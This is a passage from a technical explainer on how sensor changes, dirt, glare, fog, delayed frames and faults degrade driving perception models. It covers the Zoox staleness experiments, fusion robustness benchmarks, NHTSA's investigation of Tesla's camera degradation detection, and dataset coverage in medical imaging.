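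That figure is plausible given the geometry. If a lidar is 2 metres above the road and its lowest beam points 25 degrees downwards, the beam reaches the road 2 / tan 25° = 4.3 metres away, or a little over three metres from the side of the car. Software can't recover the lidar points missing from this blind zone, though cameras and radars may cover part of it.

Reuters published its report after one of the Volvos killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, but the US National Transportation Safety Board did not blame the missing lidars for the crash. The board found in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was far outside the blind zone. The software never classified her as a pedestrian and failed to predict her path. The board said the probable cause was that the safety operator was looking at her phone instead of watching the road, and it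 listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. Uber did not publish detection rates for the two cars, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the change of sensors affected its software.

Tesla's removal of ultrasonic sensors had a more visible effect. These sensors sit in the bumpers and measure the distance to nearby objects by timing reflected pulses of sound. Tesla had already stopped fitting radar to most of its cars when it announced in October 2022 that new Model 3 and Model Y cars would use cameras instead of ultrasonic sensors. It delivered the first of these cars with Park Assist, Autopark, Summon and Smart Summon limited or inactive, and promised to restore these functions once they performed as well as on older cars. Park Assist returned in the spring of 2023.

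The Model 3 and Model Y of that time had no camera in the front bumper, and the bonnet hid the ground just ahead of the car from the cameras behind the windscreen. To warn of a low post there, the software had to use the position it recorded as the car approached. The withdrawal of functions suggests that Tesla did not consider its camera-based replacements ready when it removed the sensors. Tesla did not publish the measurements behind its promise of equal performance, so the return of a function doesn't prove that it worked as well as before.

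Waymo reduced the number of sensors on its vehicles but kept all three main types. In August 2024, it presented a sixth-generation system with 13 cameras, down from 29 in the fifth generation, and four lidars, down from five. The number of radars stayed at six. The company said the new system built on driving experience gained with earlier generations, along with additional test driving and simulation, and would therefore reach passengers in less time than its predecessor.

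That approach fits the experiments, in which data from old sensors remained useful but detectors also needed some data from the new ones. Waymo has not said how the old software performed on the new sensors before retraining, or how much newly labelled data it needed. Its announcement therefore shows that a company with a large fleet and its own simulator expected to carry over most of its system, but other developers cannot use it to estimate how much work a sensor change would take.

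## What dirt, glare, delay and faults do to a perception model

Dirt, glare and faults often remove information from a sensor's data, and retraining can't bring it back. Replacing or moving a sensor, by contrast, mostly changes the form of the data.

### Dirt and water on a lens

Mud, snow and thick dust are opaque, so they block the part of the image they cover. But a speck much smaller than the lens opening only dims a blurred patch, because light still passes around it. Water is translucent, but *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) describes a droplet on a windscreen as an unwanted lens that distorts the image and blurs it locally. This often removes fine detail, though large shapes may remain visible.

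A contaminated lens reduces detection accuracy most for small and distant objects. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Droplet Contamination on Camera Lens Surfaces*, put real water on the glass cover of a camera and pointed it at outdoor scenes on a large monitor. With clean glass, the detector YOLOv8 scored an mAP of 0.989 for the people who appeared largest and 0.74 for those who appeared smallest. A single droplet in the centre could lower the score for the smallest to 0.12. On uncoated glass, where water spreads out, droplets larger than 3 microlitres reduced the mAP to zero.

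The researchers then sprayed the glass and tested four detectors on 600 traffic and surveillance images. The heaviest spray covered 55% of the uncoated glass and 44% of glass with a water-repellent coating. Detectors lost up to 90% of their mAP with the uncoated glass and less than 60% with the coated glass. Two of the eight researchers worked for Microsystems, a company that develops self-cleaning glass for cameras. The monitor was only a metre from the camera, and a camera focused at that distance blurs a droplet differently from one focused on a distant road.

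Detection also drops sharply in outdoor tests. In *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction*, Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal (2026) recorded a pedestrian with an exposed camera on a research car. A small detector found the pedestrian in every frame in dry weather, but in only 8.3% of frames in rain. It found the pedestrian in 41.6% of frames when a jet of air kept drops off the lens. The jet did not clear the rain between the car and the pedestrian, so if the rain was equally heavy in both recordings, water on the lens made the detector miss the pedestrian in at least a third of all frames. But each recording lasted only 100 seconds, and the rain may have varied.

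Results from one sensor don't necessarily apply to another. *Driving in the Rain*, a wind-tunnel study of lidar, found that covers on which water spreads out worked better than water-repellent ones, the opposite of the camera result. The same dirt also produces a different image when the gap between a camera's lens and its protective cover changes, so *CLP*, a 2026 dataset of real mud, droplets and condensation on lens covers, includes several gap sizes. *Benchmarking Endoscopic Surgical Image Restoration and Beyond* (Pei, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes similar problems in surgery, where condensation, blood and tissue fluid obscure an endoscope's lens.

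### Glare

Each cell of a camera's detector can record only a limited amount of light. If the highest value is 4,095, a pedestrian with a true brightness of 5,000 and a sky with a brightness of 9,000 are both recorded as 4,095. This saturation erases the difference between them. A shorter exposure would preserve the difference but make dark parts of the scene noisier.

Bright light can make objects harder to distinguish even when it doesn't saturate the detector, because some of it scatters inside the lens and spreads over the image. Suppose a cell pointing at a pedestrian normally detects 100 photons and a neighbouring cell pointing at the background detects 200. The difference is 100, with random noise of about √(100 + 200) = 17. If stray light adds 1,000 photons to both cells, the difference is still 100, but the noise rises to about √(1,100 + 1,200) = 48, so the pedestrian stands out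 only about a third as clearly. Software can subtract the extra 1,000 photons from each cell's count, but it can't remove the added noise.

The stray light also moves across the image as the car turns, which can make a detector's scores fluctuate even when the scene stays the same. Sun glare was one of the conditions in the crashes that led to the US investigation of Tesla's cameras.

### Fog, dust and missing lidar points

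In fog, less light from an object reaches the camera, and the fog scatters other light into it. In a simple model, the fraction of contrast remaining at distance d is e^(−βd), where β describes how dense the fog is. If contrast falls to 5% at 100 metres, β is about 0.03, and a pedestrian keeps 41% of their contrast at 30 metres and 17% at 60. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, on the way out and back. If it weakens at the same rate as visible light, only 17% of the usual return survives from 30 metres and 3% from 60. Once the return is too weak to register, the lidar loses the object entirely.

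Fog, rain and dust also send back some of the laser light, creating points where there is no solid object. *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023) reports that fog around a lidar produced a ring of points close to the sensor. *Modelling of LIDAR sensor disturbances by solid airborne particles* (2021) reports that light scattered back by dust also dazzled the lidar in laboratory tests. Water mist has both effects. *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2024) measured 757 points from the front of a car in clear air and 282 to 325 behind a spray of mist.

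False points make the number of returns a poor guide to a lidar's condition. *AVD* (2026), which covers a remotely operated wheelchair that relies on lidar to stop before obstacles, reports 2,025 scans, some made through mist, airborne particles or a film over the sensor. Every scan contained some returns from the area ahead. The paper states that this does not prove the lidar had detected the obstacle, since other objects left in the background could also return points.

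Dust or insects on a lidar's window can block individual beams completely. A detector may still find a nearby car using neighbouring beams, but a distant pedestrian may return points from only three or four beams even when the window is clean.

### Faults and ageing

A dead camera delivers no information, but its failure is easy to recognise if the stream stops or the image turns black. It is harder to recognise when a camera keeps sending its last image, because that image is sharp and well exposed. Delay is also hard to recognise, because a late image keeps all its information even though the scene has since changed.

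Ageing is gradual, so a check that compares each image with the previous one will not reveal it. If a lens cover loses 1% of its transparency each month, it transmits about 30% less light after three years. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) simulates several lasting defects, including broken pixels, deteriorating optics and vignetting (darkening towards the edges of the image). Software can repair much of this damage by brightening dark edges and filling in a few broken pixels from their neighbours, but it can't restore detail that a cloudy or scratched lens has blurred until it is fainter than the noise.

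### Missed objects, false objects and misplaced confidence

The rain test by Sabry and colleagues shows the simplest failure, in which a detector stops reporting a pedestrian. A detector can also fail in the opposite way, by mistaking a cloud of dust or a reflection for an obstacle. A car that brakes for every false detection endangers the traffic behind it, but a filter strong enough to remove all false detections may also remove a real pedestrian.

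A detector can also remain confident when the input contains little evidence. *GSRAIN* (2026) added computer-generated rain to reconstructed driving scenes. One detector mistook a nearby truck for a car, and its confidence in that error increased as the rain got heavier. A newer detector initially recognised the truck with a confidence of 0.63, which fell to 0.41 as the rain increased. At 8.5 millimetres per hour, it too classified the truck as a car. A system that slowed down only when confidence was low would have had some warning from the newer detector but none from the older one.

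A detector can be overconfident when part of the scene is hidden, because training teaches it to give high scores to familiar features but doesn't automatically teach it to lower those scores when its view is blocked. Reporting nothing can also be overconfident, because a detector that proposes no boxes when mud covers the lens gives the same output as it would for a clear view of an empty road.

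### A camera that is one frame late

In *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness*, Fan, Zuo and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of late sensor data at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Zoox's cars combine data from cameras, lidars and radars. The cameras and lidars record simultaneously, ten times a second, but processing or transmission can delay one sensor's data. In a 30-minute log from a busy area, some camera or lidar data arrived one frame late.

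The detector projects the lidar and radar points onto the camera image. If that image is 100 milliseconds late, a vehicle carrying the sensors at 30 miles per hour travels 1.3 metres during the delay. In the image from a sideways-facing camera, the lidar points from a stationary pedestrian can therefore fall beside her. Points from a parked car shift by the same distance but still cover most of the car.

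The researchers trained one model on synchronised data only. For a second model, they added unsynchronised samples equal to 1.25% of the original training set. To make these, they left the lidar data and labels unchanged and shifted the camera's timestamp at random by up to 100 milliseconds in either direction. They then used the image recorded closest to the shifted timestamp, which could be one frame too old or too new, and shifted the radar data separately. The table gives F1 scores in per cent. F1 combines sensitivity with precision (the share of reported objects that are real) and is low if either is low.

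| Camera during the test | Late data in training | Cars | Cyclists | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | No | 52.8 | 32.1 | 28.2 |
| On time | Yes | 52.4 | 30.8 | 28.5 |
| 100 ms late | No | 36.6 | 14.1 | 6.3 |
| 100 ms late | Yes | 52.1 | 32.1 | 26.8 |
| Switched off | No | 52.9 | 30.9 | 30.1 |

When camera data arrived late, the baseline model's sensitivity for pedestrians fell from 37.6% to 5.7%. Its precision fell from 22.6% to 7.1%, so more than nine in ten of the pedestrians it reported were false detections. Training on late samples recovered nearly all of the lost performance and barely changed the results for synchronised data. The late recordings still contained the information needed to detect pedestrians, and the model only had to learn how to use it.

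Both models received the time difference between the camera image and each lidar or radar point. The baseline therefore had the information needed to detect the delay, but it had not learned in training how to interpret a delay of this kind.

The best share of late data was around 1%. At about 20%, the model became worse on both late and synchronised data, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the late samples contaminating the rest. *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) found a similar limit with synthetic bad weather, where too much training on it could reduce robustness again. The right share probably depends on the model and the fault, so 1% is not a general rule.

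The experiment tested one company's detector on that company's private data. The camera data was late in every test frame, whereas delays on the road are intermittent, and the only delay tested was one frame. For longer delays, Fan and colleagues suggest discarding data that arrives later than a set limit, such as 150 milliseconds. The last row of the table shows why this can work for a camera, but they warn that switching off the lidar causes a much larger loss.

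### Why a second sensor can make things worse

The baseline model performed about as well without camera images as with images that arrived on time, but far worse when they arrived late. During training, the researchers had switched off one of the three types of sensor in 20% of cases, a technique called sensor dropout. The model had therefore learned to work without a camera, but not to discount plausible images that arrived late.

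Suppose a camera and a lidar each estimate a pedestrian's distance with a typical error of 1 metre, and the errors are independent. Averaging the two estimates reduces the error to 0.7 metres. If the camera degrades and its error grows to 5 metres, the average has an error of √(1² + 5²) / 2 ≈ 2.5 metres, much worse than the lidar alone. The system could avoid this by giving the camera only 1/26 of the weight, but it would have to detect that the camera had become unreliable, which training on clean data does not train it to do.

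Most detectors combine thousands of learned features instead of two distances, but the same thing can happen. Dong, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection*, call it feature leakage, because bad features from one sensor spread into the shared map of the surroundings. They tested six published camera-and-lidar detectors on nuScenes with severe simulated damage to one type of sensor at a time. The detectors averaged 69.4 mAP on clean data.

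| Simulated damage | Average loss in mAP points | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Most lidar beams removed | 51.6 | 37.5 to 65.3 |
| Lidar misaligned by 2° and 20 cm | 21.0 | 17.3 to 23.7 |
| A 90° sector of lidar points removed | 16.2 | 8.8 to 38.1 |
| Up to 95% of distant lidar points removed | 12.3 | 2.3 to 19.0 |
| Very dark camera images | 14.5 | 9.9 to 27.5 |
| Rain on all camera lenses | 12.5 | 8.8 to 21.4 |
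| All six cameras blank | 10.3 | 6.6 to 15.2 |
| 60% of every camera image covered | 6.3 | 3.8 to 9.4 |

For four of the six detectors, very dark images were more harmful than no images. The difference was largest for MoME, which is designed to handle missing cameras by using separate components for different combinations of working sensors. It lost 8.3 points when all the cameras were blank, but 27.5 when their images were dark.

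Removing most of the lidar beams reduced accuracy by far the most. (Dong and colleagues give the number of beams left as four in one place and eight in another.) *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) also found that every detector tested lost more accuracy when the lidar data were corrupted than when the camera data were. These detectors rely mainly on lidar for an object's position, so the cameras are a weak backup. The ranking of the detectors depended on the type of damage. SparseFusion lost the least accuracy of any detector when distant points disappeared and the most when a whole sector was missing.

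Averages across many types of damage can hide such weaknesses. *DepthFusion* (2025) reports that one version of its detector lost an average of 6.68 mAP points under the simulated corruptions of the nuScenes-C benchmark, and less than 3 points under bad weather. *MambaFusion* (2026), trained with a 15% probability of sensor dropout, fell from 74.9 to 68.5. But a detector that lost 4 points under each of 19 corruptions and 57 points under one other would also lose less than 7 points on average.

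Real faults can also occur together. *MSC-Bench* (2025) tested six detectors on 16 types of multi-sensor damage and found some of the most serious problems when camera data was lost and the type of lidar changed at the same time. A car maker that changes the lidar and tests it only with clean, working cameras would miss these problems.

Dong and colleagues also tried to repair the detectors by training a small extra module to correct the combined features, leaving the detectors themselves unchanged. In 51% of the training samples, at least one type of sensor was damaged. For the BEVFusion detector, the module raised the score on dark images from 58.8 to 63.2 without reducing the score on clean data. With most lidar beams missing, it raised the score only from 12.1 to 17.5, because it could not recreate the missing measurements. A fully retrained detector might have made better use of the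 remaining beams.

The large share of damaged samples did not reduce accuracy on clean data here, unlike the 20% of late samples at Zoox, probably because the main detector could not change during training. But the test used the same eight types of damage as the training, so it doesn't show how well the module would handle an unfamiliar fault. Dong and colleagues also tested the module on 200 frames from a real car with one camera and one lidar. It raised BEVFusion's score from 32.9 to 35.3 by day and from 24.1 to 29.2 at night.

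Adding a different type of sensor can help if it withstands the conditions better. In *FogDrive*, Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) simulated about 660 driving scenes, each in clear air and in three densities of fog. Adding radar to the camera and lidar improved detection at every density. The researchers trained the models on foggy scenes, so the models could learn how much to rely on each sensor.

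### Simulated and real degradation

Most of these results come from simulated damage because few driving datasets contain enough real damage. For this reason, *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) used artificial dirt and deleted lidar points at random. But a simulated fault is useful for choosing between models only if the models that handle it well also handle the real fault well.

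In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested whether a camera model's scores on artificially damaged images predict its scores in real bad conditions. The models label every pixel of a street scene and were trained on clear images of European cities. The researchers scored each model on images with 15 kinds of simulated damage and on real images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the simulated scores predicted the real ones perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were no help.

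| Simulated damage | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 kinds | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The average was therefore a reasonable guide to which models were generally robust. For specific conditions, the simulation was sometimes nearly useless, and simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did. This suggests the correlation partly reflects the general quality of the models rather than the realism of the simulation. The results for fog and night don't support Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion that "we do not need to go into the wild" to collect such images. A correlation also can't show whether the simulated losses are as large as the real ones.

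The study covered weather and darkness but not dirty lenses. *WoodScape* (2019), an early driving dataset with real images taken through dirty lenses, has about 5,000 of them, with the dirty areas outlined. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) found imprecise outlines in it and leakage between the training and test data, which can inflate a model's test results. The *CLP* dataset pairs clean images with matching dirty ones, so researchers could add artificial dirt to the clean images and check whether models rank in the same order as they do with real dirt.

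## The US investigation of Tesla's camera degradation detection

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether Tesla's cars can detect when their cameras no longer give a usable view. The investigation is based on nine crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which was fatal. In each, the car was using Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. The investigation is still open, and NHTSA has not found that the cars have a defect.

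### From radar and cameras to cameras alone

Tesla's cars used to combine cameras with a forward-facing radar, which measures distance and speed from reflected radio waves. Glare does not affect these waves, and they pass through fog and dust much better than light does. In mid-2021, Tesla began switching to cameras alone. Without radar, a car has no second type of sensor covering the road ahead, so its software has to determine from the camera images themselves whether they are good enough.

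Tesla developed a function separate from the perception network, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. The system estimates whether the camera images are clear enough for the perception network to estimate what is on the road. If they aren't, the car can warn the driver or hand over control.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has given more than one reason for dropping radar. According to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 in *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), he acknowledged in private messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar was available. He has also argued that conflicting sensors confuse the system, and that this is riskier than relying on one type, according to 试驾备忘录 in *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (2026), which its publisher labels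 as AI-generated.

The argument about conflicting sensors has some experimental support, since late or very dark camera images harmed several detectors more than missing images did. But at Zoox, a little training removed nearly all of the harm from late images, and adding radar helped in the *FogDrive* simulations. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, reports that Tesla's engineers advised against removing radar because cameras alone would be vulnerable to conditions around the car.

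### The fatal crash and the first investigation

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD struck and killed a pedestrian. The technology site Notebookcheck says the car was a Model Y and the crash happened in Rimrock, Arizona. US rules require manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance, and Tesla submitted its report on 27 June 2024, seven months after the crash. The next day, the company began developing an update to the degradation detector. The timing suggests that the report and the update are connected, but NHTSA has not published any explanation from Tesla of why the work began then.

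NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of an estimated 2,410,002 cars on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes, including the fatal one and another that injured someone. At this stage, NHTSA described the problem broadly, as a failure of the system's engineering controls to react appropriately to poor visibility.

Tesla maintains that drivers know they have to supervise the car. It had told NHTSA earlier that year that it describes the car as not autonomous and tells drivers to remain vigilant in its manual and other materials, according to *US agency raises concerns about Tesla Full Self-Driving social media posts*, a news report republished by World Auto Forum. But when sunlight washes out a camera's image, a driver looking through a clean windscreen may still see the road well, so even an attentive driver may not realise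 that the software no longer has a usable image.

In November 2024, NHTSA asked Tesla how FSD performs in such conditions (*Information Request ID PE24031-01*, 2024). Tesla replied in December and asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its answer confidential permanently. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla argued that competitors could use the material to improve their own vehicles and that "nefarious actors" could use it to smear the brand. A later reply has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Outsiders therefore know Tesla's evidence mainly through NHTSA's short summaries.

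### Missing the vehicle ahead and warning too late

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it either closes an investigation or seeks a recall. The estimated number of cars rose to 3,203,754, partly because the case now included models up to 2026. The regulator also narrowed the alleged defect to the degradation detector's failure to recognise a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

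NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation, describes two failures, one of them in perception. Tesla's replies revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. NHTSA does not say this about all of the original nine crashes, and the fatal one involved a pedestrian.

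The degradation detector also failed. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it gave no alert until immediately before the impact. A timely warning could have given the driver a chance to compensate for the perception failure.

At 100 km/h, a car covers about 28 metres per second, and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 97 metres to stop. To prevent a collision with a stationary vehicle, an alert about degraded camera images must come at least 3.5 seconds before the car would reach it. If the software waits for two seconds of poor images before giving the alert, the images must become poor at least 5.5 seconds, or 153 metres, before the vehicle for the alert to come in time. A driver who has stopped paying attention needs longer to react.

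NHTSA is investigating these delays. In a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it asked Tesla how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it, the alert and the handover to the driver. It also asked which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. The case excludes conditions that the car can clear itself, such as ordinary rain, by using the wipers, or some bright light, by changing the exposure.

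### What the update might have changed

Tesla examined the nine crashes and concluded that its update to the degradation detector might have affected three of them if it had been installed at the time. "Affected" could mean an earlier warning rather than an avoided crash.

However, three out of nine is not an estimate of how often the updated detector works, because the nine cases are all crashes. They exclude every occasion when the original detector gave a warning and the driver took over safely. Even if a detector recognised 99% of dangerous glare, its crash record would still consist mostly of its failures.

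The number nine is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. The labels in question are on crash records, not on the images Tesla used to train its networks, so these limitations are not evidence that the training data were poor.

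Calculating a crash rate for poor visibility also requires knowing how far the cars drove in it. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and car model. Those figures would show how much drivers used FSD, but not how much of that driving took place in glare, fog or dust.

In a second summary of 18 March, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA wrote that the available data raised concerns about the degradation detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated". But it also said it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, so the public evidence against the newer version is thin. NHTSA planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related, which could help show whether the update works.

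NHTSA had also requested data on 22 reported incidents in December 2025 and eight in March 2026, according to the subject lines of Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) and *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026). Adding these to the nine would be wrong because they may overlap with the known cases, and NHTSA may have ruled some of them out.

### Can photon counting overcome glare?

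Tesla addresses glare with a technique it calls direct photon counting. On an earnings call in April 2025, it said the technique eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its cameras. Tesla has not published a technical description, but the name suggests that the network receives the detector's light measurements before other software turns them into a picture for human viewers.

That could help in some cases. Suppose a camera can record values up to 4,095, and its picture software turns everything above 3,000 into the same white. A pedestrian with a brightness of 3,200 against a sky of 3,900 would be invisible in the picture, but the two would still differ in the original measurements.

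But unprocessed measurements can't separate objects once glare has saturated the detector, and they still contain noise from stray light. They also can't restore light that fog or dust has blocked. Photon counting may therefore reduce the effect of glare considerably, but it is unlikely to eliminate it in every case, and it doesn't address all the conditions in these crashes.

Photon counting is also a sensor change, because it changes how the camera's recordings reach the model. A degradation detector trained on glare in processed pictures may not recognise it in unprocessed measurements, and its old decision threshold may not suit the new scores. NHTSA has asked whether Tesla adjusted the thresholds because of photon counting, which cars and software versions use the technique, and whether it would have improved detection in each crash.

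### "Radar Saves Us"

The July letter contains 24 requests. The fourth concerns an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had submitted during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA wrote that the document appeared particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detector and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The agency asked for the related messages, technical reports, test records and data.

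The contents of Tesla's document "Radar Saves Us" are not public. *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, points out that the document's title could be literal, ironic or about one very specific technical situation. NHTSA has the document, so its judgement that the contents are relevant carries some weight, but this judgement isn't evidence that Tesla considered removing radar a mistake. Radar can also produce stray reflections and misidentify objects, so the nine crashes alone don't prove that it would have prevented any of them. A better test would compare the same software with and without radar in the same conditions. NHTSA has asked for any poor-visibility validation Tesla did before or after its 2021 switch away from radar, which may include a similar comparison.

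The regulator also asked Tesla to account for 15 public statements about FSD. In one, Musk replied to a post about FSD's difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Such statements matter to the case because a driver who believes them has less reason to take over when the view deteriorates.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. On 6 August, NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those about "Radar Saves Us", photon counting and the individual crashes (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). Neither Tesla nor NHTSA appears to have published the answers or announced an outcome by early December 2026.

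Other Tesla cases don't supply the missing evidence. Digital Trends describes an October 2026 crash in which a Tesla hit a parked police car in California. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or established that poor visibility played any part. NHTSA is separately investigating traffic violations by cars using FSD.

### Why a degradation detector needs degraded images

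In its fifteenth request, NHTSA asked Tesla about the data behind two versions of the detector, which the agency calls the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It asked how many recordings Tesla used to train, tune and test each version, and how many of them showed fog, glare or airborne dust. It also asked when Tesla expanded the datasets, and for ten randomly chosen examples of each condition that triggers the failsafe.

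None of this information is public, so a shortage of degraded images is only one possible explanation for the missed and late warnings. The threshold may have been too high, or the software may have waited too long before alerting the driver. Each problem would need a different fix. For example, new training images would not correct a delay that the designers had built in.

A degradation detector still needs such images, even though they lack the information that the perception network has lost. It only has to learn that a pale, low-contrast image may be hiding a car, not find the car. If its training data contain only clear roads and lenses covered in mud, it may mistake an even cloud of dust for an overcast sky.

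Developers could instead train a detector on clear images alone and have it flag anything unusual. But the detector might flag a clearly visible lorry because its paint is strange, and miss low sun that hides the vehicle ahead if low sun is common in the data. Developers would still need degraded images to choose a threshold and measure how many dangerous cases the detector misses.

They also need plenty of clear images, because false alarms easily outnumber correct ones when poor visibility is rare. Suppose poor visibility seriously impairs the cameras in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and the detector recognises 95% of these bad minutes but also raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. In 10,000 minutes, it would recognise nine or ten of the ten bad minutes and raise about 100 false alarms. Raising the detector's threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the detector would then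 miss more of the bad minutes or recognise them later.

Two of NHTSA's other requests concern this compromise. In one, NHTSA asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether the changes led to more missed hazards. In the other, it asks why the company changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. A yellow alert with no chime makes false alarms less annoying, but it is also easier to overlook when the system really is degraded. Tesla's reasons for the change are not public.

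Software alone can improve the detection of blocked cameras. NHTSA closed a separate investigation of a feature that lets owners move their Teslas remotely with a phone app after the company released six updates to improve blockage detection. Further updates reduced the number of blockages the system missed in wet and snowy conditions, according to NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla's Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk*. The regulator said it closed the case because the incidents were few and of low severity. A car moving slowly across a car park can stop whenever its view is in doubt, but an unnecessary stop on a motorway could cause a crash.

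## Finding out which sensor data are missing

NHTSA asked Tesla how many of its recordings showed fog, glare or airborne dust. A developer can make the same count for every sensor condition before anyone gets hurt. The developer first lists every sensor model, software version and group of settings in use, and the degraded states that engineers can foresee, such as mud on a lens or a worn X-ray detector. The developer then counts the development recordings for each entry, tests the model on those recordings, and ranks the gaps by how often the condition occurs and how much harm a failure would do.

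### From a list to a ranking

Counting examinations by machine can be enough to reveal a large gap between a dataset and the machines in use. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* covers about 40,200 UK screening examinations from 2016 to 2022. Of these, 56% came from the Lorad Selenia, a machine absent from the UK audit of 2023–24. GE machines supplied 7% of the examinations but made up 27% of the machines in the audit. No examinations are labelled as coming from the Hologic 3Dimensions, the most common machine in the audit, but some may be recorded under the Selenia Dimensions because the two machines share software version numbers.

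Ranking the gaps also requires test results. The table shows an invented programme that screens 100,000 women a year, 800 of whom have cancer. The last two columns compare each set-up with the first row.

| Set-up | Women screened a year | Cancers in development data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Extra cancers missed a year | Extra false alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A, old software | 60,000 | 1,000 | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
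| Machine A, new software | 30,000 | 150 | 90% | 80% | 0 | 2,976 |
| Machine B | 9,000 | 100 | 75% | 90% | 11 | 0 |
| Machine A, worn detector | 1,000 | 0 | unknown | unknown | 7 at most | 893 at most |

Machine B is the most serious gap if the programme considers one missed cancer worse than about 275 false alarms. Otherwise, the new software is the most serious. The programme might deal with the software first anyway, because a new threshold may be enough to fix it.

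The worn detector has no test result, but it can't cause more than about seven extra misses a year, because only about eight women with cancer are scanned on it and the model would normally find seven of them. Those women's cancers may still be much more likely to be missed than those of women scanned on machine B, and a ranking by total misses doesn't show that. In driving, a rare condition can rank first if it blinds the only forward-facing camera.

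The list grows quickly because conditions combine. Suppose a car maker tracks the lidar model, camera model, mounting position, lighting and dirt on the lens, with four possible values for each. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 full combinations but only 160 pairs of values, and 16 well-chosen combinations are enough to include every pair. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) defines the coverage of a dataset as

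coverage = valid combinations of t values in the dataset / all valid combinations of t values

where t is 2 for pairs. "Valid" rules out impossible combinations, such as a Siemens machine running GE software. The developer also has to divide continuous quantities, such as dose, into bands.

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, used coverage to choose sets of handwritten digits, which helped them find test sets that were hard for a model and training sets that made one more robust. In *MSC-Bench*, some of the worst failures came from combining lost camera data with a new type of lidar. Full coverage of pairs would include that combination, but it could miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. A single recording is enough to cover a pair, so developers also need to know how many recordings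 each pair has.

Hospitals can run their own version of this test. In a 2026 guideline, the American College of Radiology (ACR) advises them to try an AI product on local images from a variety of scanner manufacturers, models and protocols, including images of poor quality. The ACR also recommends an inventory of AI tools and their versions, to which a hospital would need to add its scanners and their settings. The guideline is not legally binding.

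### Testing conditions that nobody has recorded

A developer who has no recordings of a condition can simulate it to estimate how serious the gap is. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Soliman, 2026) did this with a freely available lung-nodule detector and 21 CT scans. At least three of four radiologists had marked each of the 126 nodules in the scans. Soliman changed one physical property at a time, adding random noise to simulate a lower X-ray dose and averaging neighbouring slices to simulate thicker ones.

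On the original scans, the detector found 57 nodules (45.2%). It found 53 at half the dose, 52 at a quarter of the dose and 52 with 3 mm slices, but only 33 (26.2%) with 5 mm slices. Sensitivity was lowest with 5 mm slices at every decision threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. (The paper sometimes calls the quarter dose a 25% reduction.)

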